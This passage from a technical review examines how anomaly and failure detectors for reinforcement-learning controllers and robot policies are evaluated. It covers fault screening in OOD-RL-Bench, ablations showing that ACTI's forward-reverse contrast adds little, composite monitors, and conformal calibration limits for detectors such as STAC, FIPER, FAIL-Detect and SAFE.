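2. Measure how much the fault changes the rollouts. Depending on the fault, this realized effect might be the root-mean-square difference between the faulty states and those of the clean twin, or the discrepancy between commanded and executed actions.
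3. Fit a curve of effect against severity that may rise or stay level but never fall. This is called isotonic regression.
4. Choose five tiers, with effects of roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest that this fault can produce in this environment.
5. Exclude the pair if its effect falls significantly as severity rises, if the curve has fewer than five distinct positive levels, or if the simulation becomes numerically unstable at high severity. For a fault that depends on an action, also exclude the pair if any of five policies meets the condition on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of clean steps.

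Suppose the average effects at severities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 5. The fitted curve replaces the 3 and the 2 with their average, giving 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5 and 5. This curve has only three distinct levels, so the researchers would try severities in between. If they could never find five distinct levels, they would drop the pair.

Of the 54 pairs, 39 passed.

| Fault | Environments where it passed | Reason for each exclusion |
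|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, feature dropout, regime switch, stuck actuator | All six | None |
| Correlation break | All but Acrobot | Too few levels |
| Observation delay | LunarLander, Breakout | Effect fell as severity rose |
| Dynamics scaling, gradual drift | LunarLander, Acrobot, Breakout | Unstable at high severity |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Acrobot, Breakout | Too few levels on HalfCheetah and Humanoid; condition met too rarely or too often on LunarLander and Ant |

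Mittag and colleagues originally required at least six faults. They lowered the minimum to four after seeing which pairs passed but before scoring any detector, and they did not change the decision on any pair. HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid have only five faults each, so the original rule could not have worked.

Mittag and colleagues set the tiers with a single pilot policy, so the actual effects may differ for the ten policies they later tested. The third tier of one fault may also be much stronger than the third tier of another, since each scale is relative to that fault's own maximum.

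### Which faults the screening removed

The procedure prevents anyone from choosing severities that favor a detector, but it excludes some faults much more often than others. It excluded 14 of the 24 pairs for delay and the three dynamics faults, compared with 1 of the 30 pairs for the other five faults.

Delay probably failed because its measured effect can shrink as the delay grows. Suppose a running robot repeats its gait every ten steps, and one of its readings follows a sine wave of height 1. The measured effect is the root-mean-square difference between that reading and a copy delayed by $k$ steps, which is $\sqrt2\,|\sin(\pi k/10)|$. It reaches 1.41 at a delay of five steps, then falls to 0.83 at eight and zero at ten. This explanation fits the four environments where delay was excluded, which are three simulated robots that run or walk and Acrobot's swinging pendulum, but Mittag and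 colleagues do not give it.

Only four faults passed in every environment, and the study's main averages use only these. The stuck actuator is the only live fault among them, so the main averages include no direct change of dynamics. However, a stuck actuator does look like a change of dynamics to a detector that receives only commands, because the same state and command now lead to a different next state.

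Mittag and colleagues report separately on the other fifteen pairs that passed. Eight of these directly change the dynamics of LunarLander, Acrobot or Breakout. The next table, calculated from the published figures, compares four detectors on these eight pairs and on the common faults. The middle column covers only the common faults in those three environments, with each environment weighted as in the last column.

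| Detector | Common faults, six environments | Common faults, same three environments | Eight direct changes of dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.747 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.853 | 0.709 |
| Window statistics | 0.898 | 0.820 | 0.678 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.729 | 0.583 |

All four detectors do worse on the dynamics faults, by between 0.11 and 0.15 when compared in the same environments, but their ranking does not change. For these detectors, the headline average is therefore a fair guide to which is best, but it overstates how well they all perform when the dynamics change. Three of the eight pairs come from Breakout, where the live faults work through the observations instead of the game's full state. Without Breakout, PEDM still averages lower on the dynamics faults (0.797) than on the common faults in the same two environments (0.896).

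Results on the fifteen additional pairs vary widely. ACTI scored 0.99 on the correlation break in Breakout and Humanoid but only about 0.68 on delay in LunarLander and Breakout. No detector exceeded 0.65 on action-conditioned dynamics in Acrobot. On the same fault in Breakout, scores ranged from 0.354 for Lyapunov divergence to 0.897 for the ACTI variant that ignores the action. PEDM, which uses the action, scored 0.600. It is odd that the best detector in Breakout ignores the action, because Mittag and colleagues designed this fault to test directly whether reading the action helps.

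The six-environment study omits LunarLander's action-conditioned fault, the hardest in OOD-RL-Bench at 0.636. It also redefines the action-conditioned fault to shrink each affected change of state by a factor of $1-0.8q$, whereas the earlier benchmark enlarged it. Scores on this fault are therefore not comparable between the two studies, despite the shared name.

There are good reasons to exclude some pairs. If the fifth tier of a fault has a weaker effect than the third, a curve of AUROC against tier is meaningless. An unstable simulation produces absurd states that almost any detector would flag, so keeping it could inflate the results. Using the same four faults in every environment also means that a difference between Acrobot and Humanoid cannot come from testing them on different faults. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that the study supports no conclusions about the excluded pairs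 and that it leaves delay and action-conditioned dynamics untested in four of the six environments.

Some of that loss looks avoidable. Dynamics scaling and gradual drift failed on the three robots because the simulation was unstable at high severity. Since each fault's tiers are relative to its own maximum, the researchers could have lowered the maximum to the highest stable severity and looked for five levels below it. They could also have tested delays of two, five and ten steps as separate conditions, without assuming that a longer delay has a larger effect. They could have made both changes without looking at any detector's score.

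## Testing the explanation for a detector's gain

Testing with well-chosen faults and severities can show that one detector outperforms another, but not why. A paper on a new detector usually claims that the detector scores higher and that a particular idea explains the gain. A designer who credits the wrong part for the gain will copy it into the next detector and may leave out the part that helped.

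Comparing a new detector with an older one shows only whether the new one scores higher, not why, because the two usually differ in many ways. To test the explanation, a researcher needs a control version of the new detector that lacks the idea in question but is otherwise the same. Mittag and colleagues built such a control for ACTI in their six-environment study, and ACTI's central idea failed the test.

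### How ACTI scores a transition

Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI) is meant to distinguish faults from moments that are merely hard to predict, such as when a lander's leg hits the ground, since both can produce large prediction errors. Mittag and colleagues reasoned that a hard moment might be about equally hard to predict backwards, so comparing forward and backward predictions could cancel the effect of the difficulty and leave that of the fault. The idea came from fluctuation theorems in physics, which relate the probability of a path to that of its time reversal. Mittag had co-written a paper on these theorems in 2003.

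ACTI trains two small networks on clean transitions. Let $\Delta s_t=s_{t+1}-s_t$ be the change of state at step $t$. The forward model $f$ predicts this change from the current state and the action. The reverse model $g$ predicts the step back, $-\Delta s_t$, from the next state and the same action. Their errors are

$$e^{\mathrm f}_t=\Delta s_t-f(s_t,a_t),\qquad e^{\mathrm r}_t=-\Delta s_t-g(s_{t+1},a_t).$$

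ACTI treats each error as a draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and a covariance estimated from clean data. This gives each model a likelihood for the observed transition, $q_{\mathrm f}$ or $q_{\mathrm r}$, and the contrast is the difference between their logarithms:

$$i_t=\log q_{\mathrm f}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_{\mathrm r}(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

With a single state variable and errors measured in units of their clean standard deviations, the contrast is $\big((e^{\mathrm r}_t)^2-(e^{\mathrm f}_t)^2\big)/2$ plus a constant. A hard touchdown that gives both models an error of 3 leaves the contrast equal to that constant. A fault that gives the forward model an error of 3 and the backward model an error of 1 lowers the contrast by 4.

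Since a fault can move the contrast in either direction, ACTI measures how far it lies from its usual clean value at the same timestep:

$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\max(\sigma(t),\epsilon)}.$$

Here $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the contrast at step $t$ in clean rollouts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The final score is the average of the last 20 values:

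$$S_t=\frac{z_t+z_{t-1}+\cdots+z_{t-19}}{20}.$$

During the first 19 steps of a rollout, ACTI averages the values it has so far.

### The three comparisons fixed in advance

Mittag and colleagues chose three comparisons before they saw any detector's results. They compared ACTI with PEDM, the strongest published detector of its kind in the study; with STI, a state-only variant that removes the action from both models; and with ACTI-Forward, which has no reverse model and starts from $-\log q_{\mathrm f}$ instead of the contrast.

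ACTI-Forward is a capacity-matched control, where capacity is roughly how complicated a pattern a network can learn. If the control used a smaller network, ACTI might do better just because its network was larger, so ACTI-Forward uses the same network design and training as ACTI's forward model, and the same calibration and smoothing. Only the individual networks are matched, so ACTI still has about twice as many parameters in total. Those extra parameters could have explained a better result for ACTI, but they are unlikely to explain why it did no better.

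One of the metrics is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalous scores that the threshold catches. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. In the ten-score example used earlier to define AUROC, a threshold of 5 catches four of the five faulty scores without a false alarm. Catching the fifth requires a threshold of 3, which also flags two clean scores and reduces precision to 5/7. The AUPRC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5/7, or about 0.94.

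The AUPRC of a useless detector equals the share of anomalous scores in the data. Mittag and colleagues note that this share is 0.5 when every faulty score has a clean counterpart from the same timestep, but about 0.67 when a test compares the last two thirds of a faulty rollout with its first third.

The table gives ACTI's result minus the other detector's, with 95% intervals in parentheses. Negative differences favor ACTI in the last two columns.

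| ACTI compared with | AUROC | AUPRC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Detection delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only variant | 0.010 (0.008 to 0.011) | 0.010 (0.008 to 0.011) | −0.022 (−0.027 to −0.017) | −6.4 (−10.6 to −3.2) |
| ACTI-Forward | −0.002 (−0.004 to 0.001) | −0.004 (−0.005 to −0.002) | 0.006 (0.000 to 0.011) | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| PEDM | 0.041 (0.037 to 0.044) | 0.040 (0.036 to 0.043) | −0.092 (−0.100 to −0.082) | −1.4 (−3.5 to 0.7) |

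ACTI clearly beats PEDM on every metric except delay, where the difference is not significant. It shows no advantage over ACTI-Forward on any metric, and ACTI-Forward has a significantly better AUPRC and a shorter delay. A reverse-only control does about as well as ACTI, with an AUROC difference (ACTI minus control) of −0.001 (−0.002 to 0.001).

Mittag and colleagues caution that these results don't prove the detectors equivalent. But the interval makes it unlikely that the contrast adds more than about 0.001 on these faults and environments, which is far smaller than ACTI's 0.041 lead over PEDM. They recommend ACTI-Forward and acknowledge that without this control they would have attributed ACTI's top ranking to the contrast. The finding is more credible because it goes against the idea that motivated their detector.

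### Why the contrast may not help

Mittag and colleagues suggest two reasons. The calibration already subtracts the usual clean value at each timestep, so it may remove much of the shared difficulty that the contrast was meant to cancel. The two models also learn from the same transitions and action labels, so their errors may be correlated and the reverse model may add little information.

Bayes' rule suggests a more basic problem. Suppose both models were perfect, meaning that they matched the true probabilities in clean data. Let $p(s_t,s_{t+1}\mid a_t)$ be the density of a pair of states among clean transitions with action $a_t$. The forward likelihood divides this by the density of the starting state, and the reverse likelihood divides it by the density of the end state. The pair's density then cancels in the contrast:

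$$i_t=\log p_{\text{end}}(s_{t+1}\mid a_t)-\log p_{\text{start}}(s_t\mid a_t).$$

A perfect contrast would therefore depend only on how common each state is, not on whether one can follow the other. If a fault moved the lander between two common positions that never follow each other in clean flight, the forward likelihood would be tiny, but the contrast would look ordinary.

ACTI's imperfect models assume Gaussian errors of constant size, so their two errors need not cancel on a faulty transition. ACTI's ability to detect faults must come from such imperfections or from changes in how common the states are. Although a more flexible reverse model would also set a higher bar for forward-only models, Mittag and colleagues suggest that it might make the contrast useful. The formula gives some reason to doubt this, because making both models more accurate would bring the contrast closer to a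 score that ignores the dynamics.

### Where the lead over PEDM came from

If the contrast doesn't explain why ACTI outperforms PEDM, another part of the design must. Mittag and colleagues measured the effects of several components by changing one at a time.

| Change | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay (steps) | Severities tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the last 20 scores instead of using one | 0.040 [0.036, 0.044] | 4.0 [3.3, 4.9] | Middle only |
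| Calibrate at each timestep instead of once for all | 0.009 [0.007, 0.012] | −16.4 [−20.6, −12.6] | Middle only |
| Give the models the action | 0.010 [0.008, 0.011] | −6.4 [−10.6, −3.2] | All five |
| Add a score for unusual state-action pairs | −0.001 [−0.003, 0.000] | 4.7 [2.4, 8.2] | All five |

Smoothing has by far the largest effect on AUROC. The score for unusual state-action pairs was meant to detect when a controller has entered an unfamiliar situation in which each transition is still predictable. On these faults, it did not improve AUROC and it delayed the alarms.

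The effects in the table are not a breakdown of ACTI's 0.041 lead over PEDM. The three positive effects sum to 0.059 and come from different severities. They also show what happens when one part of ACTI changes, not what PEDM lacks. PEDM also takes the action as input, so action conditioning can't account for ACTI's lead.

Haider and colleagues designed PEDM to score each transition on its own. Mittag and colleagues describe calibration at each timestep and 20-step smoothing for ACTI and its variants, but mention neither for PEDM. The comparison therefore seems to be between a smoothed, calibrated detector and an unsmoothed, uncalibrated one. It shows that ACTI as built outperforms PEDM as published, but not that ACTI's transition models are better than PEDM's ensemble.

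The published figures suggest that the processing could account for most or all of ACTI's lead over PEDM. That lead was largest at the weakest severity and averaged only about 0.027 at the other four, while smoothing alone added 0.040 at the middle severity. A comparison between two detectors that each use a single forward model also supports this explanation. The study's plain forward model, which predicts the next state from the state and action and scores its error without an ensemble, averaged 0.911, while ACTI-Forward's average works out at about 0.960. The two differ in how they combine errors across state variables as well as in the processing, so the gap of 0.049 does not measure the effect of either difference alone.

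A direct test would give PEDM the same calibration and smoothing. If PEDM then matched ACTI-Forward, the lesson for practitioners would be to average the scores of the detector they already have. ACTI-Forward would probably still be attractive for its speed, since even ACTI, with its two networks, took a median of 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for PEDM.

*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already tested how much such processing matters in other anomaly detectors. It combined 10 models with 4 scoring functions, the rules that turn a model's errors into anomaly scores, and varied the two independently. The choice of scoring function often mattered more than the choice of model. The best combination used a simple autoencoder that handles each sensor separately, and it beat more elaborate methods.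 A similar test for controllers would pair each of ACTI's forward model, its contrast and PEDM's ensemble with the same set of calibration and smoothing rules.

The two processing steps also have drawbacks that the average AUROC does not reflect. Smoothing delays alarms and can hide a brief glitch. Calibration at each timestep works best when every rollout reaches the same phase at about the same step. It also requires counting timesteps from the start of the task, and a robot that runs continuously has no obvious starting point.

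### What reading the action contributes

The gain from reading the action is real on this benchmark but small. It was 0.010 with clean twins and ten policies per environment, against 0.09 in the pilot, which had neither. Both changes could have contributed to the drop, but the null test for score drift suggests that the change in scoring did. ACTI's scores separated early from late steps in clean rollouts, while the state-only variant's did not. A comparison within rollouts would therefore count drift as detection for ACTI but not for the state-only variant, which would exaggerate the benefit of reading the action. Rescoring the pilot's rollouts against clean twins would show how much of the drop came from the change in scoring.

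Mittag and colleagues also explain why including the action should help. Without it, a model has to allow for every move the policy might make in a given state, so its range of plausible next states is wide and may include a faulty transition. Knowing the action narrows the range. They attribute the small gain to policies that nearly always choose the same action in the same state. The discrete policies took a random action on only 5% of steps, so the action added little information beyond the state.

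If this explanation is right, the gain should be larger for policies that act more randomly. Mittag and colleagues did not test this, which they note would require new policies and new severity settings. The existing gains vary by environment, from 0.001 on LunarLander and Breakout to 0.015 on Acrobot and 0.024 on Ant.

The action-conditioned fault gives a sharper test because it was designed to favor detectors that read the action. On Acrobot, ACTI scored 0.630 on this fault and the state-only variant scored 0.622. On Breakout, they scored 0.894 and 0.897. The lack of a clear gain is consistent with the state already revealing the action, but it also means that this fault, with these policies, barely tests whether reading the action helps.

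The state-only variant is also slightly smaller than ACTI, with a median of 14,124 parameters against 15,020, because it has fewer inputs. The difference is unlikely to matter much, but a stricter control would keep the action inputs and train the models on randomly shuffled actions. The network would then be the same size, but its action inputs would carry no information about the transition.

### Checks on the test itself

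A bug in the test can make a control's result misleading, so Mittag and colleagues ran several checks whose correct answers they knew in advance.

| Check | Result | What a failure would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Run each fault at zero severity | Rollouts identical to the clean ones | Software that alters a rollout even when it applies no fault, so that a detector could respond to the alteration |
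| Shuffle the recorded actions | State-only detectors' scores unchanged | Actions leaking into a detector that should not see them, which would spoil the comparison with ACTI |
| Change only the rewards | Transition detectors' scores unchanged; AUROC of a CUSUM detector that reads rewards rose from 0.51 to 0.96 with severity | Rewards leaking into the scores |
| Swap "clean" and "faulty" labels in blocks of 25 steps | All fifteen detectors scored significantly above the results with swapped labels | A protocol so strict that it discards real evidence, or a detector whose apparent success is within the range of chance |

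The reward check includes a positive control, a detector that should respond to the change in rewards and does. Without it, unchanged scores might only mean that the change was too weak for any detector to pick up.

Swapping labels in whole blocks matters because consecutive ACTI scores share 19 of their 20 averaged values, so they are not independent. Swapping labels one step at a time would ignore this and underestimate how much AUROC varies by chance. Blocks of 25 steps keep most of this dependence, though scores on either side of a block boundary remain related.

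These checks prevent particular errors in the comparisons, but they can't show where a gain comes from. A detector with a useless component would pass all of them as long as another component worked. Finding the useless component requires a control such as ACTI-Forward.

Internal checks also cannot replace an independent test. Mittag and colleagues proposed ACTI, built OOD-RL-Bench, chose its faults and scoring rules, and ran the rival detectors themselves. Fixing the comparisons and severities in advance limited their ability to favor ACTI, even unintentionally, but it would not correct a weak implementation of PEDM. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the ACTI results. A useful replication would start from PEDM's original code, add the same smoothing and calibration, and include faults that Mittag and colleagues did not choose.

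### A composite monitor that lost to a simpler score

Designers often combine several warning signs, assuming that more evidence will help. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested this assumption on PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The monitor inspects a planned sequence of movements before the robot carries it out. The test used recorded demonstrations in place of a learned policy's plans. Each window covered 32 transitions, or 3.2 seconds, and contained only the pusher's position and its commanded goal positions.

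Five networks learned to predict the next position from the current position and goal. The simplest transition score was the largest difference in the window between the planned next position and the networks' average prediction. Another version divided this difference by the spread of the networks' predictions. The composite monitor took the maximum of three scores: the spread-scaled difference, a measure of unusually large changes in position, and a similar measure for the commands.

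The test compared 700 unaltered windows with 5,250 that contained one of six artificial edits, such as a rotated movement or a reversed sequence of goals.

| Score | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Transition error | 0.982 | 0.997 |
| Transition error scaled by spread | 0.972 | 0.995 |
| Composite maximum | 0.957 | 0.993 |
| Spread between the networks | 0.828 | 0.968 |
| Changes in position | 0.592 | 0.901 |

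The composite's AUROC was 0.025 lower than the plain transition error's. The fairest comparison is with the spread-scaled error, because the composite contains that version. Adding the two movement measures to the spread-scaled error lowered AUROC by 0.015. The remaining 0.010 is how far the spread-scaled error fell below the plain one.

Taking the maximum of the scores can lower AUROC, even though it never lowers a score, because it may raise normal windows more than altered ones. Suppose a normal window has a transition score of 0.5 and a movement score of 1.2, because the robot moved quickly, while an altered window has scores of 1.0 and 0.6. The transition score ranks the altered window higher, but the maximum ranks the normal one higher, by 1.2 to 1.0. Or recommends recording all the measures for later diagnosis but letting only the one that works best on the task trigger the alarm.

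The average precision column, which summarizes the precision-recall curve as AUPRC does, makes the weak scores look much better than they are. About 88% of the windows were altered, so a score that ranked windows at random would reach about 0.88. The position score reached 0.901, only slightly higher.

The study also shows that a component can sometimes be ruled out without any data. One candidate measure divided the distance between every pair of positions in a window by the number of steps between them plus a small allowance. If no single step is longer than $d$, then $k$ steps can't cover more than $kd$, so this measure cannot exceed the longest single step. Including it in a maximum that already covers the longest step therefore has no effect on the result.

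The edits strongly favored the transition error because each changed either the positions or the goals but not both, which creates the mismatch that this score measures. Two of the six changed only the goals, so a score based on positions could not respond to them. The figures come from a single run without confidence intervals, and many windows may overlap because they were sampled repeatedly from the same episodes. The result is good evidence that a composite can lose to a simpler score, but it is weak evidence about which would work better on real faults.

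## Unfamiliar conditions that do no harm

A robot that learned to fold towels in one room may fold them just as well in a room with different wallpaper, even though its camera images are unfamiliar. To test a detector on such a case, a researcher changes something irrelevant to the task, checks that the policy still succeeds as often as before, and counts the alarms. A detector that measures only novelty easily fails this test, because the images are new. Every such alarm is an error for anyone who, like Haider and colleagues, wants an alarm only when performance is at risk.

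Most recent evidence comes from robots trained by imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded human demonstrations instead of maximizing a reward. These studies usually score whole rollouts, so an alarm at any point counts as a detection if the rollout fails and as a false alarm if it succeeds. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm, so a useless detector gets about 0.5.

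### Four kinds of rollout

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, grouped rollouts by whether the conditions were familiar and whether the policy succeeded. These are the approximate counts for their three simulated tasks, calculated from the published success rates:

| | Policy succeeds | Policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 269 | 181 |
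| Unfamiliar conditions | 430 | 620 |

A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm in every unfamiliar rollout and in no familiar one. On a benchmark made up only of the 269 familiar successes and the 620 unfamiliar failures, it would get the same perfect score as a perfect failure detector. On all four groups, it would miss the 181 familiar failures and raise false alarms on the 430 unfamiliar successes, and its balanced accuracy would fall from 1 to 0.58.

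Real detectors can swap ranks in the same way. The doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of familiar rollouts and 41% of those where the box had a size or shape not in the demonstrations. Two of the detectors below measure how far an image's embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes to summarize it, lies from the embeddings of images from 50 successful familiar rollouts. The third, STAC, checks whether the policy's plans stay consistent over time.

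| Detector | Familiar failures caught | Unfamiliar failures caught | False alarms, familiar successes | False alarms, unfamiliar successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the policy's embedding | 25% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Distance in CLIP's embedding | 100% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| STAC | 100% | 99% | 6% | 7% |

If the test included only familiar successes and unfamiliar failures, the two embedding detectors would have balanced accuracies of 0.99 and 0.975, and STAC would come last at 0.965. On the unfamiliar rollouts alone, both embedding detectors score 0.50 and STAC scores 0.96.

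### Erratic behavior and confident failure

Many imitation policies plan several actions at once, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out eight, the last eight actions of one plan cover the same timesteps as the first eight of the next. STAC samples many plans each time, measures how much consecutive sets differ over the timesteps they share, and adds up the differences during the rollout. It compares sets rather than single plans because a policy may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on either side, and two single plans could differ by chance.

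STAC gives a high score to a policy whose successive plans disagree. But a robot can also stall or put an object in the wrong place while its plans stay consistent. Agia therefore treats erratic behavior and lack of progress under consistent plans as separate kinds of failure. In tests that mostly produced the second kind, STAC caught only 44% of failures.

To catch the rest, Agia adds a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. It receives a description of the task, the video so far and the elapsed time, and judges whether the robot is making progress. Its answers took 14 seconds on average, which Agia considers acceptable because these failures develop slowly. Together the two monitors caught 93% of failures in those tests, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. In the box task, the model raised an alarm on every successful rollout when it was given a single image,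 but on only 9% when it was given the video.

Agia also tested the pair of monitors on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, with the chair starting in positions outside the demonstrations. After calibration on ten successful rollouts from familiar conditions, the monitors caught all ten failures and raised a false alarm on one of the ten successes. With only ten successes, the actual false-alarm rate could be from below 1% to about 45%.

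STAC has performed worse in tests by other researchers. On rollouts of the block-pushing task PushT released with Agia's work, Römer and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for STAC, while Agia reports more than 0.90. One difference is that Römer and colleagues added up scores over a recent window instead of keeping a running total for the whole rollout. They argue that a running total detects failures largely because failed rollouts last longer. On a block-sorting task, they measured 0.48, no better than guessing. They explain that a policy's plans can change greatly when it settles on one of several good options, so a harmless decision looks erratic.

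### Requiring both novelty and uncertainty

FIPER, the detector Römer and colleagues propose, raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain. It measures novelty in the policy's own embedding because, they argue, differences there are more likely to affect the policy than differences in the raw image. For example, new wallpaper will not raise the novelty score if the policy's image encoder ignores wallpaper.

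FIPER passes the embedding to two neural networks. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change. The second, $f$, learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful familiar rollouts. The novelty score for an observation $O_t$ is the distance between their outputs:

$$s(O_t)=\lVert f(O_t)-g(O_t)\rVert .$$

The two nearly agree on familiar observations, and the gap is usually larger on observations that $f$ was not trained on. A larger gap may not be enough to identify failures, though. In Agia's box task, a detector based on distance in the policy's embedding raised an alarm on every success under unfamiliar conditions.

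The second score measures uncertainty over actions. FIPER samples a batch of plans, divides the space of robot positions into cells, and computes the entropy for each planned timestep:

$$E=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$. Suppose 16 of 32 sampled plans pass an obstacle on the left and 16 on the right, each group within a single cell. The entropy is 1 bit. If the 32 plans land in 32 different cells, it is 5 bits. The variance could be just as large in the first case as in the second, although only the second policy is really unsure.

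Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and PushT) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They used 1,500 test rollouts across the simulated tasks and 20 for each real task. They fitted FIPER only on successful rollouts in familiar conditions, 50 per simulated task and ten per real one, so all failures and all changed conditions were held out. The changes included new block sizes, a different T in PushT, a twisted rope and new starting positions for the chair.

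| Alarm condition | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | False alarms on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high (FIPER) | 0.78 | 91% | 35% |
| Either score high | 0.53 | 100% | 95% |

The best of four earlier detectors averaged 0.69. Novelty alone scored 0.67 and uncertainty alone 0.74, so combining them seems to help. However, Römer and colleagues chose the window length and the type of threshold for each detector by its performance on these same tasks. FIPER may have had some advantage because it had two windows to adjust, while each earlier detector had one.

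The 35% figure also combines familiar and unfamiliar successes, so it does not show how often harmless novelty causes an alarm. Römer and colleagues show that both of FIPER's scores are higher on average in familiar failures than in unfamiliar successes, as they should be. But they also found that a larger gap between average scores does not guarantee better detection. One earlier detector had a larger gap between failures and successes and still raised false alarms on 76% of successes.

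### What conformal calibration promises

FIPER sets its thresholds by conformal prediction, a way to limit false alarms without assuming that scores follow any particular distribution. Take 19 successful rollouts, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the largest of the 19. A twentieth successful rollout is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most one in twenty. In general, with $n$ calibration rollouts and a desired false-alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ highest scores, where

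$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the twenty rollouts is equally likely. This holds if the same policy produced them all independently under the same conditions. The argument applies only to successful rollouts and does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures.

Even when exchangeability holds, the false-alarm limit is guaranteed only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 rollouts, about one set in seven (0.9¹⁹ = 0.135) gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%. Small sets also rule out low limits. Ten rollouts cannot guarantee a limit below 1/11, or about 9%, because $k$ would then exceed ten. Römer and colleagues calibrated their two real tasks on ten rollouts each and averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%, most of which are too low for ten rollouts to guarantee.

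Testing a detector under shifted conditions deliberately breaks exchangeability. The calibration rollouts come from familiar conditions and the new rollout does not, so its score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among theirs. If unfamiliarity raises the score, as gusts did for the lander's shaking detector, the new rollout will probably rank highest even when the policy succeeds. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for successes in unfamiliar conditions, where a novelty detector is most prone to false alarms.

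FIPER's results are consistent with this. The 35% false-alarm rate came from a time-varying threshold that the false-alarm proof does not cover. That threshold did best on a measure that also rewards early alarms. With the two thresholds that the proof covers, false alarms averaged 16% and 13%, against an average limit of 5.5%. Unfamiliar successes probably account for much of the excess. Römer and colleagues also reused the novelty model's training rollouts for calibration, which the proof does not strictly allow. A model's scores tend to be lower on its own training data, so this could have set the thresholds too low. The two covered thresholds also caught fewer failures than the time-varying one, 72% and 59%, although the first matched its balanced accuracy of 0.78.

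### A green towel and a crumpled one

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the guarantee did not hold on a real robot. Their method, FAIL-Detect, combines a score learned from successful demonstrations with a conformal threshold that varies over time. The best score, logpZO, comes from a model that learns to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which tends to be too long when the observation is unfamiliar.

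The tests of FAIL-Detect covered four simulated tasks, using 2,000 rollouts, and two tasks for a real two-armed robot, using 50. In simulation, the shift was a camera that moved up 10 cm partway through the rollout. When the real robot had to fold a towel, the shift was that the towel was crumpled and had a blue spatula beside it. When it had to wipe up a spill, the shift was a green towel, since the demonstrations had only white and gray ones. FAIL-Detect was fitted and calibrated without any failure data.

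Average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Both figures use the score that did best in each setting, and a user could not know in advance which score that would be. Thresholds set on familiar rollouts worked well after the camera moved. On the real robot with unfamiliar starting conditions, most scores did worse with these thresholds, and some raised alarms on nearly every successful rollout.

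Xu and colleagues found that setting the threshold on successful rollouts from each condition worked better on the real robot. That makes exchangeability plausible again, but someone has to collect successful rollouts with the green towel before the detector can monitor a robot using it, so the approach cannot help with a change that nobody anticipated.

They also suggest that some of these alarms may have been justified, since the robot was often slow or jerky when it succeeded in unfamiliar conditions. Perhaps such rollouts should count as failures, provided the researcher sets a limit on time or jerkiness before scoring any detector. If the researcher instead reclassifies a success because the detector raised an alarm, no false alarm can count against it.

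### Tasks the detector has not seen

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions is routinely given new tasks, and an alarm on every one would make it useless. *SAFE* (2025) tests detectors for vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Its own detector is a small network that takes the policy's internal features as input. Because it is trained on both successful and failed rollouts of several tasks, it learns to detect failure rather than novelty.

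The simulated tests ran three policies on LIBERO, a set of ten household tasks, with 50 rollouts per task. They ran a fourth policy on SimplerEnv, which has four tasks for each of two robots, with 100 rollouts per task. Three LIBERO tasks and one SimplerEnv task per robot were held out from the detector. The LIBERO policies had already been trained on that benchmark, so its held-out tasks were probably new only to the detector. The table gives AUROC for whole rollouts.

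| Detector | All four policies, seen tasks | All four policies, unseen tasks | SimplerEnv, seen tasks | SimplerEnv, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (proposed) | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbors, cosine distance | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.713 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.888 | 0.747 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.884 | 0.528 |

The four detectors perform almost the same on seen tasks. On unseen tasks in SimplerEnv, Mahalanobis distance falls nearly to chance, while the proposed network's score drops by only 0.047. Testing on seen tasks alone would not have revealed this main difference between the detectors.

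In LIBERO, the simulator stops as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed rollouts always last longest and a detector could tell them from successes perfectly just by counting steps. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one.

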